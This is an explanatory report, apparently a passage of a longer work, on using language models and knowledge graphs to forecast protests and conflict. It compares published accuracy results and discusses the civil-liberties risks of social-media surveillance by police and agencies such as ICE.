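Some forecasters now give event records to language models. They first arrange the records as a temporal knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each have a subject, a relation, an object and a time. For example, (teachers' union, protest against, state governor, 12 May) means that the union protested against the governor on that day. Together, the facts form a network with a dot for each person or organisation and a dated arrow for each event.

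Older programs for forecasting from such graphs needed training on tens of thousands of past events. In *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning*, Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues (2023) found that a general language model could do nearly as well with no extra training, using only a list of up to 100 past events in its prompt. In this method, called in-context learning, the model picks up a pattern from the prompt while its parameters stay the same. DARPA helped pay for the research and required the method in its 2026 call for proposals.

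### A prompt made of events

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whom a teachers' union will protest against on 16 May. In this invented example, the prompt lists the union's recent actions in the researchers' format and stops partway through the last line:

| Prompt with names | Prompt with index numbers |
|---|---|
| 2 May: [Teachers' union, criticise, 0. Education ministry] | 2 May: [7, 3, 0. 12] |
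| 5 May: [Teachers' union, negotiate with, 0. Education ministry] | 5 May: [7, 4, 0. 12] |
| 9 May: [Teachers' union, protest against, 0. Education ministry] | 9 May: [7, 5, 0. 12] |
| 12 May: [Teachers' union, protest against, 1. State governor] | 12 May: [7, 5, 1. 15] |
| 16 May: [Teachers' union, protest against, | 16 May: [7, 5, |

A language model predicts how a text continues, and here the text should continue with one of the labels, 0 or 1. If the model gives "0" a probability of 55 per cent and "1" a probability of 40 per cent, it forecasts a protest against the education ministry, with the governor as the second most likely target.

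Two very simple rules can answer the same question. One picks the most frequent target in the list, which is the ministry, and the other picks the most recent, which is the governor. Lee and colleagues compared both rules with GPT-NeoX, an open language model with 20 billion parameters, and with several programs trained for the task. These are the shares of questions on which the first choice was correct, for ICEWS events from 2014 and 2018:

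| Method | ICEWS, 2014 | ICEWS, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 22.8% | 12.0% |
| Most frequent | 24.3% | 14.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.4% | 19.6% |
| Best trained program | 33.2% | 22.3% |

The language model clearly beat both rules. It did less well on a small set of ACLED records of fighting and attacks on civilians in Cabo Delgado, a province of Mozambique. It was right 32.4 per cent of the time there, compared with 44.6 per cent for the best trained program.

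The researchers also replaced every name and action with an index number, as in the right-hand column. This changed the accuracy of GPT-J, a smaller model, by only about 0.4 percentage points on average, so the model could predict from patterns in the list without using the meanings of words such as "union" or "protest". Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the dates, and it could fall further when they also shuffled the events. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 18.6 per cent with the names and 16.2 per cent without them, but both scores were below those of the two simple rules.

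The figures in the table come from tests in which the model received the true events of each day before it forecast the next. When it forecast further ahead from its own earlier predictions, its score on the 2014 data fell to 24.7 per cent, only 2.5 points above the "most frequent" rule. This second test is closer to the situation of a commander who wants two weeks' warning, because the events of the days in between have not happened yet.

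The method's forecasts also can't include anyone missing from the list. If the union has never protested against the supreme court, there is no label for the court, so the model can't forecast the first such protest.

A more basic limit is that every test question comes from an event that took place. The question already includes the fact that the union will protest on 16 May, and the model has to supply only the target. It never has to predict whether there will be a protest, so it can't raise a false alarm. A high score therefore would not show that the model could warn of a protest.

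### Forecasting what kind of event comes next

Ahrabian and colleagues set a task slightly closer to a warning. They gave models the parties and date of an event in POLECAT and asked for its type, such as a protest or an agreement. The models still did not have to predict whether something would happen between those parties on that day.

The researchers tested nine small and medium-sized language models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the 100 most recent events involving at least one of the same parties, the best model was right 40.6 per cent of the time. A simple rule, picking the most frequent type of event in the list, was right 43.3 per cent of the time. The best models beat this rule only when the list was less relevant. With recent events from anywhere in the world, for example, the best model scored 29.9 per cent and the rule 26.5 per cent.

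Programs trained on the graph did better than all nine models. On events from 2023 and 2024 they scored between 48 and 50 per cent, while the "most frequent" rule reached almost 47 per cent with a well-chosen list. The best of these specialised programs therefore beat simple counting by about three points, despite having years of training data.

Some of the difficulty comes from the format, in which each fact has one subject and one object. A trade deal between China, Japan and South Korea does not fit, and splitting it up makes one deal look like three. In the POLECAT data that Ahrabian and colleagues used, about one event in four had more than two main parties. They developed a format that keeps all the parties in one record. It gave more accurate forecasts than a common workaround and cut the computing time by more than half.

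Larger models would probably do better. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy rose with model size and list length, and in the POLECAT test some models improved by 2.7 to 8.4 points when they could write out their reasoning first. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any in either test.

### When a model has already read the answer

Tests on past events can overstate a language model's forecasting accuracy because its training text may include news reports of what happened. Suppose a model can reproduce the answers to 30 per cent of the questions from its training text and forecasts the rest with 40 per cent accuracy. It will score 58 per cent on the test (30 + 0.7 × 40), but it will be right about future events only 40 per cent of the time.

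The age of the standard tests is a serious problem for evaluating language models. *Evolving Beyond Snapshots* (2026) still uses GDELT and three sets of ICEWS events. According to *Bridging Graph Structure and Knowledge-Guided Editing for Interpretable Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026), which compares several language models on ICEWS data, the three sets cover 2014, 2018 and the years from 2005 to 2015. Researchers normally train on the earliest 80 per cent of the events and test on the latest 10 per cent. This method is sound for a program that learns only from those records, but a language model may already have been trained on text about the whole period.

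One remedy is to hide the names of those involved. Ahrabian and colleagues swapped country names throughout their data, so that a record about France might refer to Kenya. Accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points and fell by at most 2.3, which suggests that the models were relying on the list rather than on memory. The index numbers in the 2023 study offer similar protection.

Another approach is to test only on events from after the model's training ended, as *Integrate Temporal Graph Learning into LLM-based Temporal Knowledge Graph Model* does with POLECAT records involving Iran, Israel or Egypt. Such a test soon becomes unsuitable for newer models, because their training data will include those events. A model that can search the web may also find an article written after the supposed forecast date.

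A live test like OSI's avoids these problems because there is no answer yet for the model to recall or retrieve. But researchers have to wait for the events to happen.

### Forecasting whether violence will get worse

Conflict warning systems in regular use mostly forecast monthly totals of violence, not single events. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run ViEWS, which forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, for countries and for grid squares about 55 kilometres across. ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence and protests, forecasts the number of violent events up to six months ahead.

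Both systems rely heavily on records of past violence. ViEWS also uses slower-changing information, such as population and political institutions. Social media contribute mostly indirectly, because ACLED's staff use some trusted accounts as sources for their records.

Wars tend to continue, so a forecast that next month will resemble this month is hard to beat. Officials often want to know whether the violence is about to get much worse, which is harder to predict. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested forecasts of such escalation with ACLED data from 22 countries. The study defined escalation as deaths over the forecast period exceeding 130 per cent of their recent level, which happened in 132 of the 660 test cases.

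Nemkova compared two language models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, with a logistic regression, the kind of formula that the Duke team used for ICEWS. In the first test, the language models received only the country's name and the dates. In the second, they also received the trend in the number of violent events over the previous three months. The regression had 11 inputs describing recent violence, none of which identified the country.

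| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.3, country and dates only | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 0.333 |
| Always forecasting an escalation | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.3 with event counts | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.168 |

The language models' forecasts seemed to depend on the country rather than on what was happening there at the time. Llama forecast an escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage relative to their level of violence, including Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o forecast no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage by that measure, so it missed all five escalations that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova counted 0.29 articles per violent event in Myanmar and 63.9 in Israel.

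The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage. The first test gave them only a country's name and a date. The second added counts of events, although the question was about deaths, while the regression had recent death figures. Both language models were also well behind the best available in 2026.

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tests a similar task more fairly, by including 60 days of conflict statistics, economic data and the forecasts of two conventional models in the prompt. Escalations occurred in 21 per cent of its 310 main test cases, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would be right 79 per cent of the time.

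Nemkova's regression did best, but its warnings were still unreliable. Based on the figures in the results table, it caught about 78 of the 132 escalations and issued about 256 warnings, roughly 70% of which were wrong.

### How language models do on general questions

Language models have made much more progress on the questions that forecasting contests usually ask. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals won by an average of only 0.26 points per question. If the two sides were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time.

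The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. People still took the top four places in the summer's individual ranking. Choosing the right bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12.08 points.

ForecastBench, another live comparison, supports the same conclusion. It tests AI systems against "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier contests. In July 2026 its organisers published the result as *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

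Entrants in these contests are given the questions and the dates when the answers are due, unlike systems that forecast protests. Metaculus's spring contest had 297 scored questions over about five months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. EMBERS issued about that many alerts every six days, and for each it had to predict the town, date, population and reason without being given a question.

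A language model could provide the same coverage by answering one question per town per day, but this would bring back the problem of rare events. For example, a region with 1,000 towns might have protests on 1,000 of a month's 30,000 town-days. If a model catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly forecasts a protest on 5 per cent of the other town-days, only about 36 per cent of its protest forecasts will be correct.

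Information about local protests and strikes is also scarcer. Anyone can find dozens of analysts' estimates of Tesla's deliveries, but the only public sign of a coming strike in a small town may be an announcement on local radio. Success in these contests is good evidence that language models can weigh information once they have it, but much weaker evidence that the information needed for a city-level protest forecast exists.

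### Combining people, statistics and language models

IARPA studied how to combine human and machine forecasts before language models were good enough to compete. Its Hybrid Forecasting Competition ran for nearly three years and ended in May 2020. Research teams built systems that used both people and statistical models to answer the same questions about politics, economics and health.

In the first trial, in 2018, hundreds of volunteers and paid online workers answered more than 150 questions alongside automated models, according to Beger (2019). Beger's group supplied one team with a program that forecasts from past figures. Such a program can project an oil price from earlier prices, but it has much less data to use when the question is whether a minister will resign.

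*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger test, with 1,085 people and 398 questions over eight months. The hybrid system gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with a good record, and corrected for overconfidence. It was more accurate than a system that used people alone. IARPA puts the programme's gain at 10 per cent over the human-only baseline. The researchers suggest that hybrid systems could answer more questions with fewer people.

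IARPA opened the same questions to the public in a contest with $200,000 in prizes. According to ODNI's *IARPA Announces the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge to Improve Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2018), competitors received a live stream of the crowd's forecasts and could combine it with any other data. As in OSI, the judges rewarded lead time as well as accuracy. The sample questions, such as who would win Egypt's presidential election, again had a preset subject and date.

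*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four language models on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a betting market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best model's Brier score was 24.94 per cent worse than that of the existing forecasts. But combining the language models' forecasts with the existing ones improved the existing forecasts' score by 3.35 per cent.

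A less accurate forecaster can help if its disagreements tend to point in the right direction. The study combines a market's forecast with a model's like this:

combined forecast = market + λ × (model − market)

If λ is 0, the model has no influence, and if it is 1, the model replaces the market. The best value over a set of questions is:

λ = −average of [(model − market) × (market − outcome)] / average of (model − market)²

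As before, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In this invented example with two events, the best value of λ is 0.25:

| | Market | Language model | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event A, which happens | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| Event B, which doesn't happen | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.065 | 0.085 | 0.0625 |

The model is less accurate than the market overall, but the market's forecast was further from the outcome for event A than for event B. Moving the market's forecasts for both events slightly towards the model's therefore improves the forecast for A more than it worsens the forecast for B.

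λ was chosen with hindsight in this example, whereas Tiwari and colleagues set their weights using only questions whose answers were already available at the time of each forecast. But the language models' forecasts were retrospective. The researchers required each model's training to have ended at least 31 days before the forecast date and gave the models no web access, but they acknowledge that they can't completely rule out leaked answers.

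In a separate comparison, the gain fell by about half when a model was given the existing forecast before making its own, probably because the model then had less independent information to add. The models also changed the forecast less where many people had already taken part in a market or crowd forecast.

This suggests that a warning system could use a language model as a second opinion on a statistical forecast. But only 520 of the questions came from statistical sources, and ACLED was one of five such sources. The average gain is therefore weak evidence about forecasts of violence in particular.

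### DARPA's plan to listen to the radio

DARPA hopes that new data will improve forecasts in some regions. In 2026 it invited small companies to build a system that forecasts conflict from local radio, local news, and audio from channels on services such as Telegram and WhatsApp. The target regions are Central and Southeast Asia, East and Northeast Africa, and South America. DARPA argues that AI developers have already used nearly all the good text on the open web, while much of what people say on local radio has never appeared online.

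The company would record radio stations that stream online and place receivers in the region to pick up the others. A speech recognition program would transcribe the recordings, native speakers would correct the transcripts for around $5 an hour, and the corrected text would help train a better program for that language. The system would then add the events it found to a temporal knowledge graph and use in-context learning to forecast from it.

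DARPA cites research in which about 50 hours of transcribed speech in a language gave usable results, and about 200 hours cut the share of wrong words to around 10 per cent. Those recordings were clean and had one speaker at a time, so noisy radio discussions will probably need more. DARPA expects only about 15 per cent of transmissions to contain speech, so collecting 200 hours of it would take about 1,300 hours of recording, or nearly eight weeks of one station around the clock.

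The main targets are:

| Month | Target |
|---|---|
| 3 | Begin collecting radio and measure the precision of current forecasts |
| 6 | Forecast 10 days ahead and halve the rate of false positives within countries |
| 9 | Forecast two weeks ahead |
| 12 | Reach 90 per cent precision and compare forecasts with and without radio |
| 18 | Test whether fear or anger in speakers' voices gives extra warning |

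DARPA puts the precision of the best current forecasts at about 80 per cent, with a warning time of about five days. Raising precision to 90 per cent would cut the false alarms in every 100 warnings from 20 to 10.

Whether that is impressive depends on what counts as a correct forecast, which the call does not define. EMBERS ended OSI with 87 per cent precision and an average lead time of almost ten days, but under loose matching rules. Nemkova's regression had a precision of only about 30 per cent, because it had to forecast a marked rise in deaths. The call also doesn't require a comparison with a base-rate model. In a region with daily fighting, forecasting fighting in two weeks' time could reach 90 per cent without any radio data.

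DARPA warns that high precision can hide missed events. Suppose 400 violent incidents take place in a remote region and newspapers report 100 of them. A system issues 50 warnings, 45 of which match a reported incident. Its precision is 90 per cent and its recall of reported incidents is 45 per cent, but it has identified only about 11 per cent of all 400 incidents.

The agency therefore wants to measure what it calls accuracy once radio has given a fuller picture of events, and to see it rise by 30 per cent between months 6 and 12. The test could be circular if the same broadcasts supply both the forecasts and the list of events used to score them, because a system would then get credit for predicting what its own sources will report. A list drawn only from newspapers would penalise correct forecasts of incidents that newspapers missed, as OSI's list could. A list from independent local observers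 would avoid both problems.

The comparison with and without radio should be the most useful result, just as a similar test of social media was the most useful result from EMBERS. The call closed on 19 August 2026, so even a company that started work that autumn would not reach this test until late 2027.

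## Who uses the forecasts, and the risks to protesters

Analysts in several branches of the US government used EMBERS's alerts. Muthiah and colleagues noticed that some wanted as many alerts as possible, including doubtful ones, and sifted them with their usual methods. Others concentrated on one country, such as Venezuela, and wanted only reliable alerts. They used these alerts as data to answer questions such as whether disruption in world oil markets led to unrest. Both groups could get what they wanted by changing the threshold for an alert's predicted quality score.

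The audit trail and automatic summary helped an analyst check an alert before relying on it. The summary for the protest forecast in Caracas on 18 February 2014 shows five similar warnings in the previous 30 days, all from the last two days, a sign that something had just changed. The evidence included an article from 17 February, and the summary mentions a march to the Interior Ministry planned for the next day. An analyst could see that EMBERS had probably found an announcement. The analyst might also doubt the alert's prediction that the protesters would come from the business sector, because the summary lists students and the opposition leader Leopoldo López among the main players.

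### Uses outside intelligence work

Muthiah and colleagues suggest that forecasts could help people whose travel or supply chains a protest might disrupt. An embassy could tell staff to stay home, an aid agency could reroute a convoy, and a factory could order parts early. But the researchers give no example of anyone using EMBERS in these ways, so its value to civilians is unproven.

There is better evidence of police using social media to prepare for a protest. In a diary published by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, a researcher describes hearing about a protest planned for that evening. A quick search of social media and the group's record showed that its protests had always been peaceful and brief, so fewer public order officers were needed. The researcher did not use an automated forecast, and a police body has reason to publish a flattering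 example, but the case shows that advance information can lead to lighter policing as well as heavier.

### The EMBERS team's defence

Muthiah and colleagues argue that protests give governments useful information. Elections let voters judge past decisions but are rarely about a single issue, while a protest shows that people care enough about an issue to give up their time for it. But protests also take people away from work and require police to manage the crowds, and a few violent people can endanger everyone else. A forecast might let a government make concessions early and avoid these problems.

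The team accepts that both democracies and dictatorships could abuse such forecasts. It argues against banning the research and says the right safeguard is transparent and accountable government. It also sees a possible benefit under dictatorships, whose rulers often don't know what citizens think. Better information might encourage them to negotiate a peaceful transition to democracy, as authoritarian governments did in Chile, Uruguay and six other Latin American countries.

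One weakness in the argument about concessions is that a forecast may rest on retweets, which take almost no effort and so are weaker evidence of strong feeling than a march. An OSI alert also left out the size of the crowd and its exact demand, which a minister would need to know. It did give the date and town, which the police would want.

Forecasts could also harm protesters in dictatorships. A ruler who learns that many people are ready to protest may negotiate, or may arrest the organisers before a crowd forms. In Granovetter's model of a riot, removing one person with a low threshold can stop 99 others from joining, so a government that knows who will act first may need to arrest very few people. Dictatorships also lack the accountable institutions that the team relies on as a safeguard.

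### Three objections

The most direct objection is that an alert can help a government stop a lawful protest. How much it helps depends on what the police already know. In England and Wales, for example, organisers of a march must normally give the police six days' notice, so a forecast of an ordinary march adds little. A forecast adds more when the organisers have not told the authorities, and these organisers may be planning a riot or may be peaceful people who are afraid of the police.

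People may also post less if they know that officials are watching. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in June 2013. Penney studied reading rather than posting, but posting under one's own name seems riskier. If critics stopped posting, forecasts would also get worse, because they depend partly on those posts.

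Errors may fall mostly on groups the police already watch. Suppose two groups each hold 100 peaceful marches a year. The police monitor all of the first group's marches and 20 of the second's, and their software wrongly predicts violence at 5 per cent of the marches they monitor. The software produces five false warnings about the first group and one about the second, although both behaved the same way.

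Software can also make more mistakes about some groups than others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. A program that looks for threats could have a similar fault.

### Geofeedia and the platforms' rules

Geofeedia, a Chicago company, sold police a tool for searching public posts by place and topic. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California learned about Geofeedia's access to social media data after requesting records from 63 law enforcement agencies in the state. *Facebook, Instagram, and Twitter Provided Data Access for a Surveillance Product* (Cagle, 2016) describes the records.

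Instagram had given Geofeedia a stream of public posts, including any attached locations. Facebook had provided posts about chosen topics, and Twitter a searchable database of public tweets. Geofeedia claimed more than 500 law enforcement and public safety clients. Police used the data to track protesters in Ferguson, Missouri, and in Baltimore, according to ACLU findings reported by Fortune (2016).

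Facebook and Instagram ended Geofeedia's access on 19 September 2016. Twitter suspended it on 11 October, the day the ACLU published its findings. Facebook said Geofeedia had broken its terms, according to *Firm linked to social media surveillance loses data access* (2016). But Cagle points out that neither Facebook nor Instagram had a public rule specifically against using their data for surveillance.

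Twitter had such a rule, and had added stricter terms to Geofeedia's contract that February. But in July, Geofeedia was still advertising its product to police for "monitoring for protests". The rule had little effect until outsiders obtained Geofeedia's emails.

In March 2017 Facebook and Instagram also banned developers from using their data to provide surveillance tools. The monitoring of protests continued under the new rules. *Stop the Chill* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a 2025 report that Los Angeles police had used another company's tool, Dataminr, to monitor protests about Gaza. Whether such a tool breaks the rules depends partly on whether a platform regards protest alerts as news or surveillance.

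### The British police unit

In July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls in Southport, in north-west England, and riots followed in many towns and cities. In May 2025 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, concluded in *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* that forces had not given enough priority to intelligence about disorder. It found no conclusive evidence that any particular group had planned and coordinated the riots. A system that looks for organisers' announcements is therefore poorly suited to forecasting such riots, which gives police a reason to monitor a much wider range of posts.

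In a letter to a parliamentary committee that July, the policing minister, Diana Johnson, described plans for a national team to monitor social media and advise local forces on threats to public safety. Newspapers presented it as a unit for monitoring opinions about migration, as in The Independent's *Elite police unit to monitor social media for anti-migrant posts*. The blog post *Telegraph Whips Up Panic Over Police Using Social Media Intelligence* (2025) points out that the letter does not mention anti-migrant sentiment.

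By August 2026, the team had nevertheless referred 106 individual posts to local police forces, according to the Free Speech Union's *Elite police squad reports over 100 social media posts to local forces* (2026). It made 50 of those referrals in June, after protests in Southampton over the police's handling of a student's murder. The Free Speech Union campaigns against such monitoring, but its figures come from freedom of information requests. The figures don't show whether the posts were threats of violence or lawful opinions, so they are weak evidence that the team is suppressing protest.

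Another British case had no clear connection with disorder. Documents released with *Government monitoring X for people who publicly criticise Prevent* (Smith, 2026) show that a unit linked to the Home Office gathered information about people and organisations that criticised Prevent, the government's counter-extremism scheme.

### The United States and France in 2026

In December 2026 the *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an investigation into US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Wilkins's *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (2026), the agency had sought contractors to monitor nine platforms in real time and send it daily reports of "negative references to ICE". ICE then hired Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million (YAC News, *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs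 of criticism*, 2026).

ICE's stated purpose is to identify threats and dangerous activities that could disrupt its work. A government document from May 2025 also allows contractors to draw up psychological profiles of users, find their exact locations and recover their deleted messages, according to MATR's *UC Berkeley uncovers ICE’s plans to surveil social media in real time* (2026).

Monitoring threats to officers is a legitimate aim, but criticism is a very poor indicator of a threat. If 100 of a million online critics were dangerous, a program that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would also flag about 10,000 harmless people.

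ICE's social media monitoring has led to a lawsuit under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Critics fear that the monitoring will lead people to stop posting, and an ICE document describes not posting as a way to opt out (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit*).

In France, a public online map helped people organise the protests of 17 October. Mushro (2026) describes in an opinion article, *France’s Protests Reveal Europe’s Expanding Surveillance of Dissent*, how visitors marked roundabouts, toll booths and refineries on the map. A forecaster could use such a map to predict where people would gather without identifying any of them. But Mushro writes that the government also put spyware on organisers' phones and used cameras with software that scans crowds for possible violence.

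Organisers can respond by hiding their plans. Mushro gives the example of Tsunami Democràtic, a Catalan movement that organised protests in 2019 through its own app. New users had to scan a code from an existing member, and the app released the location of each action shortly before it began. A system like EMBERS would have found little public warning of these actions. Such secrecy protects protesters from open source forecasting but also gives governments more reason to use spyware and informers.

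### Forecasting crowds and tracking people

IARPA refused to fund the tracking of individuals under OSI. This matters because a false alarm about a person may lead to a police visit or a lasting record, whereas one about a crowd may send police to an empty square.

In practice, the same data can serve both purposes:

| System | Information about crowds | Information about individuals |
|---|---|---|
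| EMBERS | Town, date and type of protester | Public figures named in summaries, and the original posts in the audit trail |
| Geofeedia | Posts from a place or about a protest | A "user track" feature |
| British police team | National picture of protest-related activity | Posts referred to local forces |
| ICE's contractors | Daily reports of criticism | Profiles and locations |

EMBERS's audit trail could identify people, although the system was not designed to follow them. An analyst needs the original tweet to check that the teachers in Mérida are planning a march, and the tweet may come from the organiser's own account. A safer design would hide usernames and let an analyst see them only after giving a reason that someone else could review. This would not protect a well-known figure such as López, whose name appears in the news, or an organiser whose account someone could find by searching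 for the tweet's exact words.

### What the law allows

US, British and EU law all restrict records about individuals more than forecasts about crowds. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights. Agencies may keep such records if a statute or the person concerned allows it, or if the record is relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity. The last exception could cover much police monitoring.

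British police may look at public posts. Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *Internet Intelligence and Investigation Policy* (2024) calls social media a "rich and cost-effective" source of intelligence. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, police need authorisation for covert surveillance that is part of a specific investigation and likely to reveal private information about someone. Under the Home Office's code of practice, a brief look at a public profile is unlikely to need authorisation, but repeated checks may. The Human Rights Act 1998 also requires any interference with privacy, speech or assembly to have a legal basis and be proportionate.

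In the EU, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 allows police to process data that reveal political opinions only when strictly necessary and with safeguards. They also need a ground such as a law that authorises the processing, or that the person has clearly made the data public. A public call to march might meet that last condition. The AI Act of 2024 bans systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It does not ban forecasts of where a crowd will gather, and does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

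Americans for Responsible Innovation wants US law to go further. It proposes that Congress bar any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations' posts. IARPA treated a focus on whole populations as a safeguard, but the group considers it the danger, because software can examine everyone's opinions at once. The ban would cover programs that measure how people feel about the government. It would probably not cover a program that only detects announcements, such as EMBERS's model for planned protests, even though that model would be more useful to a government that wanted to stop a march.
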